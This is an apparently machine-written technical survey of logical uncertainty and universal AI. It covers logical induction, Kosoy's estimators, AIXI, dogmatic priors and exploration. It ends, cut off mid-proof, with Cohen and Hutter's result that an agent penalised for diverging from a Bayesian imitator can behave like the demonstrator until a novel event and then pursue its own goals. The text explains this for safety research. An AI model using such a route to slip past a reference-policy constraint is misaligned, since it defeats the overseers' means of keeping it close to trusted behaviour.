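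After seven coins, there have been 1,111,111 forecasts, a million of them about the seventh coin. A forecaster who always says one half has a total loss of 277,778. If the seventh coin lands heads, the gambler who always bets on heads has lost at most 111,111, even if all the earlier coins landed tails. If it lands tails, the same limit applies to a second gambler who always bets on tails. After every coin, the total loss of one of the two gamblers is lower than that of the best possible forecaster by at least 15 per cent of the number of forecasts. No forecaster can bring its average shortfall against both gamblers to zero, because that would require guessing the coins correctly.

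Giving later forecasts less weight works only if the weights suit the delays, and any choice of weights fails if the series of coins grows fast enough. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor compare two forecasters only on questions that they answered after seeing the result of the previous question in the comparison. This counts only one of the gambler's bets on each coin, so the gambler soon falls behind. Their algorithm, EvOp, uses these comparisons and converges to the best forecasts on any subsequence for which one of its forecasters gives the true probabilities.

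The drawback is that each comparison can use very few questions. If the answer to question $n$ arrives at question $10^n$, a comparison can use question 1, then question 10, then question ten billion. The general bound on EvOp's convergence time applies the delay function repeatedly in the same way, and Garrabrant and colleagues say calling it weak "is an understatement". They also leave open how to match the best available forecaster when none gives the true probabilities.

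### The Benford test

A fixed computation has a yes-or-no answer, so there is no clear correct probability as there is with coins, and comparing forecasts requires another standard. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) propose a minimal standard in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. Their test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that begins with $3^3=27$ and $3^{27}$, which is about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and the sequence keeps growing faster. The forecaster must give a probability that the $n$th number starts with the digit 1.

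In the ordinary sequence of powers of 3, about 30.1 per cent ($\log_{10}2$) of the numbers start with a 1, as Benford's law predicts. If the huge numbers show no pattern that a fast program can exploit, 30.1 per cent is the only reasonable forecast for them, and a forecaster passes the test if its probabilities converge to that value. Since someone could build this number into a program, the generalised test requires a forecaster to give the right frequency on every sequence of statements whose truth values fast programs cannot distinguish from flips of a biased coin.

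*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt to pass the test with a time-limited form of Solomonoff induction. The algorithm draws random programs, which may use randomness, until one quickly reproduces all the answers known so far. It then uses that program's output as its prediction for the new question.

This probably fails, because it rewards programs for making later answers consistent with earlier guesses. Suppose an early question was whether both or neither of two numbers, one moderately large and one much larger, start with a 1. By Benford's law, the probability is $0.301^2+0.699^2$, or about 58 per cent. Later, the algorithm has to forecast whether the larger number starts with a 1. By then it has time to compute the smaller number, which does start with a 1. The two questions now have the same answer, so consistency with the earlier guess favours a forecast of 58 per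 cent, although the right forecast is still 30 per cent.

A program that repeats its earlier guess gets both questions right or both wrong. It gets both right with probability 0.58 if the larger number starts with a 1, and 0.42 if it doesn't. A program that guesses afresh, choosing a 1 with probability 0.3, gets both right with probability only 0.17 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Programs that repeat themselves therefore come to dominate the forecast, which moves to 0.58. This argument is informal and is clearest when the data contain only these two kinds of question. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction* suggests combining only probabilities computed with equal resources, but leaves open how well this works.

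Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a different algorithm passes the generalised test. For each statement, the algorithm considers short programs $X$ that define a class containing it, and short programs $Y$ that select part of that class. Let $f$ be the proportion of true statements among the $Q$ settled ones that both programs accept. A candidate probability $P$ then receives the penalty

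$$\max\left(\ell(X),\ \frac{|f-P|\sqrt Q}{\ell(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right).$$

For each $Y$, the algorithm uses the $X$ that gives the lowest penalty. It then picks the $P$ whose penalty is lowest against the worst $Y$. Suppose the statement belongs to a class $Z$ that looks like flips of a coin with bias $p$. If $P is close to $p$, taking $X=Z$ keeps the penalty bounded against every $Y$. If $P$ stays away from $p$, taking $Y=Z$ makes the penalty grow without limit as statements are settled, whichever $X$ the algorithm uses. Concluding that the algorithm also passes the original Benford test requires assuming that the first digits in that sequence look random to fast programs.

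### Logical induction

The Benford algorithm learns frequencies, but its probabilities may not converge for statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the separate tests with one criterion, based on a market. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day $n$ is the forecaster's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs.

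A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Each day, its holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false consistent with the proofs published so far. For example, if the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share every day. Its risk stops growing once the proof appears, and every later share brings a profit of 50 cents. A market is a logical inductor if no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit it.

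Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Trades must vary continuously with prices, so for any trader there are prices at which it gains nothing by trading. The algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and approximates such prices for the combined trader.

Under this criterion, the price of every statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability and dominate the universal prior. If a fast program can list endlessly many theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ converges to 1, however long its proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The price of the statement that its $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1, long before anyone can compute that output. If digits of π at certain remote positions look random to fast strategies, then for each such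 digit, the price of the statement that it is a 7 converges to 10 per cent.

The proof about theorems uses a trader that buys a share in a theorem whenever the price is below $1-\varepsilon$, waits until the theorem is proved, collects its profit and starts again. If the price were too low infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profits from a limited stake. As in EvOp, each bet must wait for the result of the previous one. If the trader can bet on the $n$th theorem only on day $n$, and that theorem's proof appears on day $10^n$, a trader that buys on day 1 collects its first profit on day 10 and its second on day ten billion at the earliest.

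The criterion guarantees that the error on such a sequence eventually stays below any given $\varepsilon > 0$, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also show that a logical inductor remains one after changes to its prices on finitely many days. Its forecasts could therefore be arbitrary for the first trillion days without violating the criterion, since no fast trader can make unlimited profits in that time. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls the criterion a partial solution.

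### Kosoy's optimal predictor schemes

Vadim Kosoy measures average error over questions of a given size instead of performance on one endless sequence. Her optimal predictor schemes appear under another name in Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, and let questions of size $k$ come from a distribution $\mathcal D^k$. A polynomial-time estimator $P$ is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival $Q$,

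$$\mathbb E\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ becomes negligible as $k$ grows. The guarantee concerns only the excess over the best rival. If one-way functions exist, there are questions for which the constant forecast one half is optimal. Its error is $\tfrac14$, although unlimited time would reduce the error to zero.

An optimal estimator also leaves almost no error that a fast program could correct. Suppose a fast program $S$ takes values between $-1$ and $1$, and the average of its product with the error $P(x)-f(x)$ is $c$. Then the estimator $P-cS$ has a mean squared error at least $c^2$ lower than that of $P$. If no rival can improve on $P$ by more than 0.0001, $c$ is at most 0.01 in absolute value. For example, let $S$ be 1 when $P$ is between 70 and 80 per cent, and 0 otherwise. If such forecasts are common enough,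 the bound on $c$ implies that about 70 to 80 per cent of those answers are yes.

Kosoy's main construction requires a way to generate random questions together with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. This can be easy even when answering is hard. For example, one can multiply chosen primes to get a large number whose prime factors are already known. The algorithm generates such questions, tests every program up to some length on them within a time limit, and answers the real question with the program that has the lowest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits and $20^4=160{,}000$ samples whose yes-or-no answers are exact, the chance that any program's measured error differs from its true average by more than 0.01 is below one in ten million.

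This predictor uses a single program, but the samples protect it from most gerrymandered programs. An exception that affects one question in ten shows up in about 16,000 of the samples. One that affects a single question in a billion probably won't show up in any, but it adds at most a billionth to the average error. The learner never has to wait for an answer to a real question.

Kosoy's bounded form of Solomonoff induction applies the same method to sequences. It draws a random program, favoring shorter ones, runs it for a limited time, and treats the start of its output as the question and the next bit as the answer. It then looks for the short predictor with the lowest average error over many such samples. Kosoy expects this predictor to also be optimal for each individual source that is fast enough, but doesn't fully prove this. As with networks trained on random programs, a low average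 error is little evidence of low error on any one rare source.

The error term is also weak. Kosoy's existence theorems define small error so that a polynomial increase in resources makes only a small difference. This is possible because the error cannot fall below zero. If it starts at $\tfrac14$ and the time limit is squared repeatedly, at most 25 of the squarings can lower it by 0.01 or more, but these could come anywhere in the sequence. Starting from a thousand steps, 25 squarings give a limit with about 100 million digits.

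### What each approach promises

Logical induction covers questions for which nobody can generate worked examples of the same size, such as distant digits of π, but its guarantees apply only in the long run. Kosoy's estimators perform well on average compared with fast alternatives at every large enough question size. This holds only for questions drawn from a specified distribution, and any particular answer may be wrong.

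Kosoy doubts that probabilities are meaningful for questions that may never be settled, such as whether odd perfect numbers exist. A bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime, by contrast, can be settled in a known time. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to both kinds of question, and its market constrains them. Suppose neither of two statements is provable, but a proof shows that at least one is true. If each share pays \$1 when its statement is true, ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, cost \$5 and are worth at least \$10. The prices must therefore eventually add up to at least \$1, even though neither statement will ever be settled.

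The closest results to a bound at a definite time come from online learning with delayed feedback. In *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, Quanrud and Khashabi bound the excess loss over the best fixed choice by a constant times $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. Ignoring the constant, if every delay is 100 rounds, the bound over a million rounds is 10,000, or 1 per cent of the number of rounds. It rises to 2.6 per cent if the delay at round $t$ is $\sqrt t$, and to about 71 per cent if the delay is $t$. In the last case, adding more rounds does not lower the percentage.

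Later work adapts the learner to the delays in its feedback. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adjust its learning rate given the delay of each piece of feedback, even when delays are unbounded. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) adds hints about losses still to come and also handles unbounded delays. These methods can help when delays grow more slowly than time. In the coin example, delays grow at least in proportion to time, and no method can bring the average excess over both gamblers to zero.

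## From predictions to actions

The guarantees so far apply to a forecaster who watches a sequence and eventually learns the right answers, but someone who acts learns only what followed the action they chose. A commuter who drives the same road every day can learn to predict that road almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about every other road, and driving the first road more will not correct the mistake.

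### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an extension of Solomonoff induction to agents that act. In each cycle $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, where each percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The prior over percepts is

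$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

which is the universal prior with the actions as an extra input.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action $a=\pi(h)$ after every history $h$. Its value in an environment $\nu$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h,a)\bigl(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^\pi_\nu(h a e_t)\bigr).$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the weight that the agent puts on the reward at step $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ on, which must be finite. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 0.7 has a value of 0.7. AIXI is a policy that maximises this value with $\xi$ in place of $\nu$. The calculation includes what the agent would learn from each percept, so AIXI explores when the expected gain in later weighted reward exceeds the weighted reward it gives up by exploring.

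### Untried actions

The total error bound also holds in this setting. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that if the true environment $\mu$ is computable, the expected squared errors of $\xi$ add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln2$ along every fixed sequence of actions.

The theorem covers every sequence of actions, but the agent carries out only one. For any other sequence, the theorem guarantees only that the agent would have learned to predict the results if it had acted that way. It doesn't limit the errors in the agent's current beliefs about them. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that AIXI's choices approach the best ones only if its forecasts also converge for the actions it does not take, and this convergence is not guaranteed.

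An agent's choice of actions can keep an arbitrary program from ever being tested. A program with a timed exception fails when the step for that exception arrives. But if a program differs from the true one only in what it predicts for an action the agent never takes, its weight relative to the true program stays at the prior ratio forever.

### Never leaving a routine

Suppose an agent has followed a routine that pays a reward of $r$ per step, and two programs fit its whole history. According to one, leaving the routine would pay 1 per step. According to the other, leaving brings zero reward forever, an outcome that papers on AIXI call "hell". If the hell program has a share $w$ of the posterior, staying is worth $r$ and leaving is worth $1-w$. The agent therefore stays whenever

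$$w>1-r.$$

As long as the agent stays, both programs make the same forecasts, so $w$ doesn't change and the agent never finds out which program is right.

| Length of the hell program compared with the harmless one | Its share of the posterior at every step | The agent never leaves if the routine pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 0.889 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.5 |
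| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 0.111 |
| 7 bits shorter | 99.2% | 0.0078 |

If the hell program is the harmless one with an added exception, it is longer, so it deters the agent only from small improvements. With ten extra bits, it deters the agent only from gains of less than one part in a thousand. It can deter the agent from larger improvements if the machine happens to give the exception a short code.

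An agent that overrates an untried action tends to try it and discover the error, but an agent that underrates one has no reason to try it. So even if programs that overrate untried actions started with the same weight as programs that underrate them, experience would remove more of the ones that overrate.

Limits on computation can make this worse. A learner that considers only some of the programs may include the hell program but not the harmless one, in which case $w$ is 100 per cent. A time limit does not exclude the hell program, since printing zero rewards takes almost no time, but it may well exclude a program that computes in detail what happens outside the routine.

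### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a general version of the example in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the best action is always $\pi$'s action, as long as the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a value above $\varepsilon$.

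The proof defines an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, and pays zero reward from then on. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The new prior is universal because it contains $\xi$ with a fixed positive weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$ keeps a posterior share of $0.5/0.505$, or 99 per cent, as long as the agent follows $\pi$, because its percepts then have the same probability under $\nu$ and $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ earns no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. Following $\pi$ has the same value under the new prior as under the old one, which is more than 0.01. The agent therefore departs from $\pi$ only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

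$\xi'$ predicts nearly as well as $\xi$. It gives every series of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that $\xi$ does, so its total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher. This difference soon stops mattering for prediction, but it can determine every action an agent takes.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on simple tasks. If the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI earns the same, which is less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing. In a casino with several slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at any machine with a positive average payout, even if another pays more.

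Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that care only about the first $m$ steps. Their machine reads $m$ random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Averaging over these bits makes the percepts independent of the actions, so every policy is equally good. This machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which makes it easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one.

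Requiring short translations to and from an ordinary machine, an idea Leike and Hutter consider, would not rule out all such machines. A dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can simulate the ordinary one using about 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the translation has to describe $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the ordinary machine, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also presupposes a choice of ordinary machine, which would itself need to be justified.

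Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), pairs each environment with a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy $\pi$ but punishes any departure from it, and then puts most of the prior weight on these copies. The same reweighting works for a bounded class of programs if the copies fit within its limits, so the construction does not depend on incomputable mixtures.

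### What happens to the claim that AIXI is optimal

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program can learn or solve problems significantly faster. This is his main claim, but he does not present it as a theorem, and he gives two examples of why a bound like the one for predictors cannot hold.

In the first example, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments. Hutter thinks it is unfair to blame an agent for one wrong decision made without information, and suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards.

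The second example has no irreversible mistakes. Suppose one of $2^{20}$ actions always gives reward 1 and the others give 0. An agent that knows nothing else has to try them one by one, and in the worst case it errs 1,048,575 times. A predictor that saw the correct answer after each guess would need to see it only once. The agent can make on the order of $2^K$ errors in an environment of complexity $K$. This is the same order as the worst case for single-program prediction, but here averaging over all programs doesn't help.

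Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy at the first point where the two act differently and gives the rival no reward from then on, so the rival cannot do at least as well in every environment.

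The other main claim was that AIXI scores highest on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is a policy's value under the universal mixture. The measure depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different machine defines the measure, and on a suitable machine a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

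The value AIXI expects from its own behavior still converges to the true value. Bayesian agents that look far enough ahead also learn to act optimally in one important class of environments. In these environments, the outcome depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to every state, so a single mistake cannot ruin its prospects.

### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable agent, AIXItl. He rejected a more direct approach, which would replace $\xi$ with a mixture over environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, and then search all possible futures. He rejected it because the resulting agent would outperform only weak competitors. In chess, for example, it would beat only players who search the game tree by brute force, who play poorly for the time they use.

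AIXItl searches over policies instead. In each cycle, a candidate program outputs an action together with a number $w$, its claim about the future reward it will obtain. AIXItl takes the action of whichever program claims the most. This would reward boasting, so a program may take part only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself, that is, that $w$ never exceeds the program's expected reward under $\xi$. The procedure is as follows:

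1. Go through all strings of $l_P$ bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps each. A program that does not finish in time gets a claim of zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, pass the resulting percept to all the programs, and continue.

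Such proofs exist because the expected reward under $\xi$ can be approximated from below. A program can run environment programs for a limited time, add up the rewards found so far and output the sum as its estimate, which is never too high.

Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l t$ steps, so with the earlier limits of 40 bits and a million steps, choosing a single action would again take weeks. Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, and even for $l_P=1{,}000$ the number of steps has over 300 digits.

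Hutter proved that in every history AIXItl claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee covers the reward claimed, which can be less than the reward a program would earn. For example, AIXItl follows a program that will earn 5 and can be proved to earn 5 over one that will earn 9 but can be proved to earn only 4. Hutter acknowledges this and adds that a program may have trouble continuing a strategy that another one started, as a chess player would when taking over someone else's game.

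The proofs also don't test whether the prior is reasonable, because they compare claimed rewards with the rewards expected under $\xi$. If $\xi$ is dogmatic, a program that recommends leaving the routine can't be proved to have a high expected reward under $\xi$.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built an agent that could run on an ordinary computer. It replaces the two parts of AIXI, the mixture over all programs and the search over all futures.

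Context-tree weighting provides the mixture. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history, including the actions. It may use only the last bit in some situations and the last five in others. At each leaf, it estimates the probability of a one as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed that context.

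There are 458,330 such trees of depth at most five, and the number is roughly squared with each further level. An algorithm averages over all of them exactly without listing them. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the shorter version of the work, gives the rule. Let $P_{\text{leaf}}$ be the probability that a node's own estimates give to the data seen in its context, and let $P^0$ and $P^1$ be the results for the two longer contexts below it. Then

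$$P=\tfrac12P_{\text{leaf}}+\tfrac12P^0P^1,$$

except at the maximum depth, where $P=P_{\text{leaf}}$. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, six of them at depth five. The factors of one half add up to a prior that favors small trees. At depth two, for instance, the tree that ignores the context has weight $\tfrac12$ and the other four trees have $\tfrac18$ each.

This mixture has the same error bound as $\xi$, plus a term for how far the best tree is from the truth. A tree that uses only the last few dozen bits can't count to a million, so the class leaves out most timed exceptions, along with many true rules.

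Searching all futures takes time of order $(|A||E|)^m$ for $|A|$ actions, $|E|$ percepts and $m$ steps. Four actions and 16 percepts give about $10^{18}$ futures over ten steps. The agent instead samples futures from its model, favoring actions that have done well in earlier samples or have rarely been sampled. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the correct values under the model. Because the samples come from the model, they can show that an unfamiliar action is worth testing in the real environment only if the model already assigns enough probability to futures in which testing it leads to high reward.

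In tests published in 2011, the agent learned several small games from experience without being told the rules. They included tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Veness and colleagues called the results encouraging. The tests show that averaging over a simple class and planning by sampling can work together on small problems, but they did not include a dogmatic prior.

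### How far AIXI is from computable

Assuming that AIXI is computable leads to a contradiction. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 at every step once it acts differently. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some prior weight, say $2^{-100}$. After enough steps without reward, AIXI would correctly expect less than $2^{-100}$ from its own policy. But it would expect at least $2^{-100}$ from departing, so it would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

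The forecasts of $M$ are at least limit computable, because estimates of them converge, but AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable under its original definition.

One difficulty in choosing the best action is that two actions may have exactly equal value. If an agent's estimates of the two values keep getting closer, it can never tell from them whether the values are equal. It doesn't need to know if it accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

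The other reason is that the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops producing percepts, and another gives a reward of 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever. The original AIXI takes the second. It must therefore determine which futures go on forever, and for some universal machines this cannot be computed even if the agent accepts errors of $\varepsilon$. With the value function given above, which counts every reward the agent receives, an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine, and $\varepsilon$ may shrink over time at any computable rate.

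Leike and Hutter regard this as achieving their goal of a limit-computable perfect agent. The agent is perfect only relative to its prior, and it has to act at a definite time, when its estimate may still be far from the limit.

### Forced exploration

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior by testing actions that it expects to be bad. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp mostly acts like AIXI but adds periods of exploration. In every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior, the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality, and Leike and Hutter (2017) describe it as the only known nontrivial, objective notion of optimality for general agents. In general, no agent can meet the stronger requirement that the gap itself go to zero with certainty.

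Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. It also shows that the total reward lost grows more slowly than time if the environment is also recoverable, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to a position as good as the one it would have had without its mistakes.

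In the example above, suppose the hell program has 99 per cent of the posterior and the routine gives a reward of 0.5. AIXI never leaves the routine, but Thompson sampling draws the harmless program on average once in every hundred draws, and then leaves. If leaving is harmless, its reward doubles permanently.

If leaving does lead to hell, Thompson sampling will eventually leave too, and then earn nothing forever. The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in hell all policies are equally good. Leike and Hutter criticize weak asymptotic optimality for the same reason, since an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose a great deal of reward. When mistakes can be irreversible, no agent can keep its losses small in every environment, as Hutter's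 example with the fateful first action shows.

In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that forced exploration is needed. The participant argues that an agent with a good prior already explores as much as it should, while for an agent with a bad prior, an initial learning period may not rule out the environments that cause disaster later.

The second point is right about a learning period of fixed length. A program can predict that leaving the routine is harmless until step one million and fatal from then on, and no test before that step counts against it. This is why BayesExp and Thompson sampling never permanently stop exploring. The first point assumes that someone can recognise a good prior, and there is no accepted test for one. But if leaving really might be fatal, an agent with a sound prior is right to stay, and forcing it to explore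 makes it worse off by its own estimate.

### Missing probability and embedded agents

Recent work reconsiders two assumptions in the definition of AIXI. The first concerns programs that stop printing, which make the probabilities that $\xi$ assigns to the possible next percepts sum to less than one. The value function gives these cases zero reward, and earlier work interpreted them as the agent's death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions and relates the missing probability to imprecise probability theory, in which an agent may leave part of its belief uncommitted. The Choquet integral, a tool from that theory, in this case values the uncommitted part at the worst outcome that remains possible.

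Suppose an action leads to a reward of 0.6 or 1, each with a probability of 45 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent of the probability is missing. If the missing probability means death, with a reward of 0, the action is worth 0.72. If it means ignorance, and the lowest possible reward is 0.6, the action is worth at least 0.78. An agent that could get 0.75 for certain would refuse the action in the first case and take it in the second.

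Treating missing probability as death also makes the agent's choices depend on an arbitrary zero point for rewards. If every reward is 1 lower, death still counts as zero, so the certain option is worth −0.25 and the risky one −0.18, and the agent now prefers the risky one. Both Choquet values fall by exactly 1, so the choice based on them stays the same. This matters more for a bounded learner than for AIXI, because every program that runs out of time adds to the missing probability. An agent that treats that probability as death would avoid actions merely because their consequences take long to compute.

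The second assumption is that actions come from outside the environment, but a real agent is part of the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI's prior, which takes the actions as given, with a universal prior over the joint sequence of actions and percepts. Dropping the action probabilities from a joint distribution gives a model of the kind AIXI uses, and every such model arises this way. The paper notes that this correspondence does not seem to hold when only distributions that an algorithm can approximate from below are allowed, so the two priors may differ in substance.

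A joint prior makes the problem of untried actions harder in one respect. After 1,000 steps of routine, it assigns high probability to the routine continuing. A program that treats the agent's choice between two actions as a coin flip needs one bit per step to encode the choices, so it is at a 1,000-bit disadvantage to a program that always predicts the routine. To evaluate leaving the routine, the agent conditions on an action that the leading program rules out. The remaining programs include some that make an exception at exactly this step, which takes perhaps 60 extra bits to specify. These far outweigh the coin-flip program, even if it correctly predicts what would happen after leaving, so the forecast for the untried action comes mainly from programs with arbitrary exceptions.

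*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of embedded agents that learn alongside one another, repeats the result on dogmatic priors and suggests exploration such as Thompson sampling to reduce the problem. Exploration has the same limits for an embedded agent, and an irreversible mistake may damage the agent itself. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is empty. The robot can't then learn that it should have recharged, so Hutter concludes that it needs some built-in ability to survive before it starts to learn.

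## Optimising against a Bayesian imitator

Hutter's robot lacks a built-in ability to survive. One way to give an agent that ability is to have it first learn to imitate a trusted human demonstrator, then pursue reward with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Developers of language models commonly do something similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximised only a learned reward could exploit errors in that reward. Training therefore typically subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often one that has learned from example answers.

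Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to a reference policy is weak protection if the reference is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator always keeps some weight on programs that act like the demonstrator until something new happens, then act differently. A reward-seeking agent can choose to act as those programs predict.

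### The direction of the divergence

The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\beta$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the sequences of actions the agent might take. If the actions depend on observations, Cohen and colleagues use the observations that make the sum largest. The result is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that the agent's actions would give an onlooker that they came from $\pi$ rather than $\beta$.

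Suppose $\beta$ shows some behavior in one run out of 1,000. A policy that shows this behavior every time, and otherwise acts like $\beta$, has a divergence from $\beta$ of $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. An agent limited to a divergence of $b$ bits can show with certainty any behavior that has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$ under $\beta$. The divergence is infinite for a policy that shows behavior $\beta$ never shows.

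Because of the second property, Cohen and colleagues don't blame the choice of KL divergence. They also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an agent could follow a disastrous plan about 1 per cent of the time, even if the reference policy were perfect and never followed it.

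The problem arises from replacing the demonstrator with an imitation. Suppose the demonstrator $\tau$ never presses a certain button, but the imitator $\beta$ presses it with probability 1/1,000 because the data have not ruled it out. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ is only 0.0014 bits, so $\beta$ is an excellent imitator. An agent $\pi$ that always presses the button has a divergence of about 10 bits from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator. More generally, Cohen and colleagues point out that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ can both be arbitrarily small while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ is infinite.

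Training an imitator reduces only $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$. The error bounds for universal mixtures limit the same quantity, since they average over data the demonstrator produces. They do not limit the probability ratio for actions the demonstrator never takes.

### A variant of every hypothesis

Theorem 1 in the paper shows how cheaply an agent can exploit this. Let $\xi$ be a universal mixture that has seen a history $h$, in which the early actions came from the demonstrator. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function (here $U$ is not a universal machine), and let $E$ be a kind of event that occurs at the end of $h$ for the first time. $V^*$ is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve from that point, with $\xi$ also serving as the model of the environment. Choose any target $v$ below $V^*$. The proof then has four steps:

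1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected utility above $v$. The search succeeds because such policies exist. Call the resulting policy $\pi^*$.
2. Take any program $s$ that predicts the demonstrator, and build a variant $s'$. The variant checks whether $E$ has happened. If not, it runs $s$, and if so, it acts as $\pi^*$.
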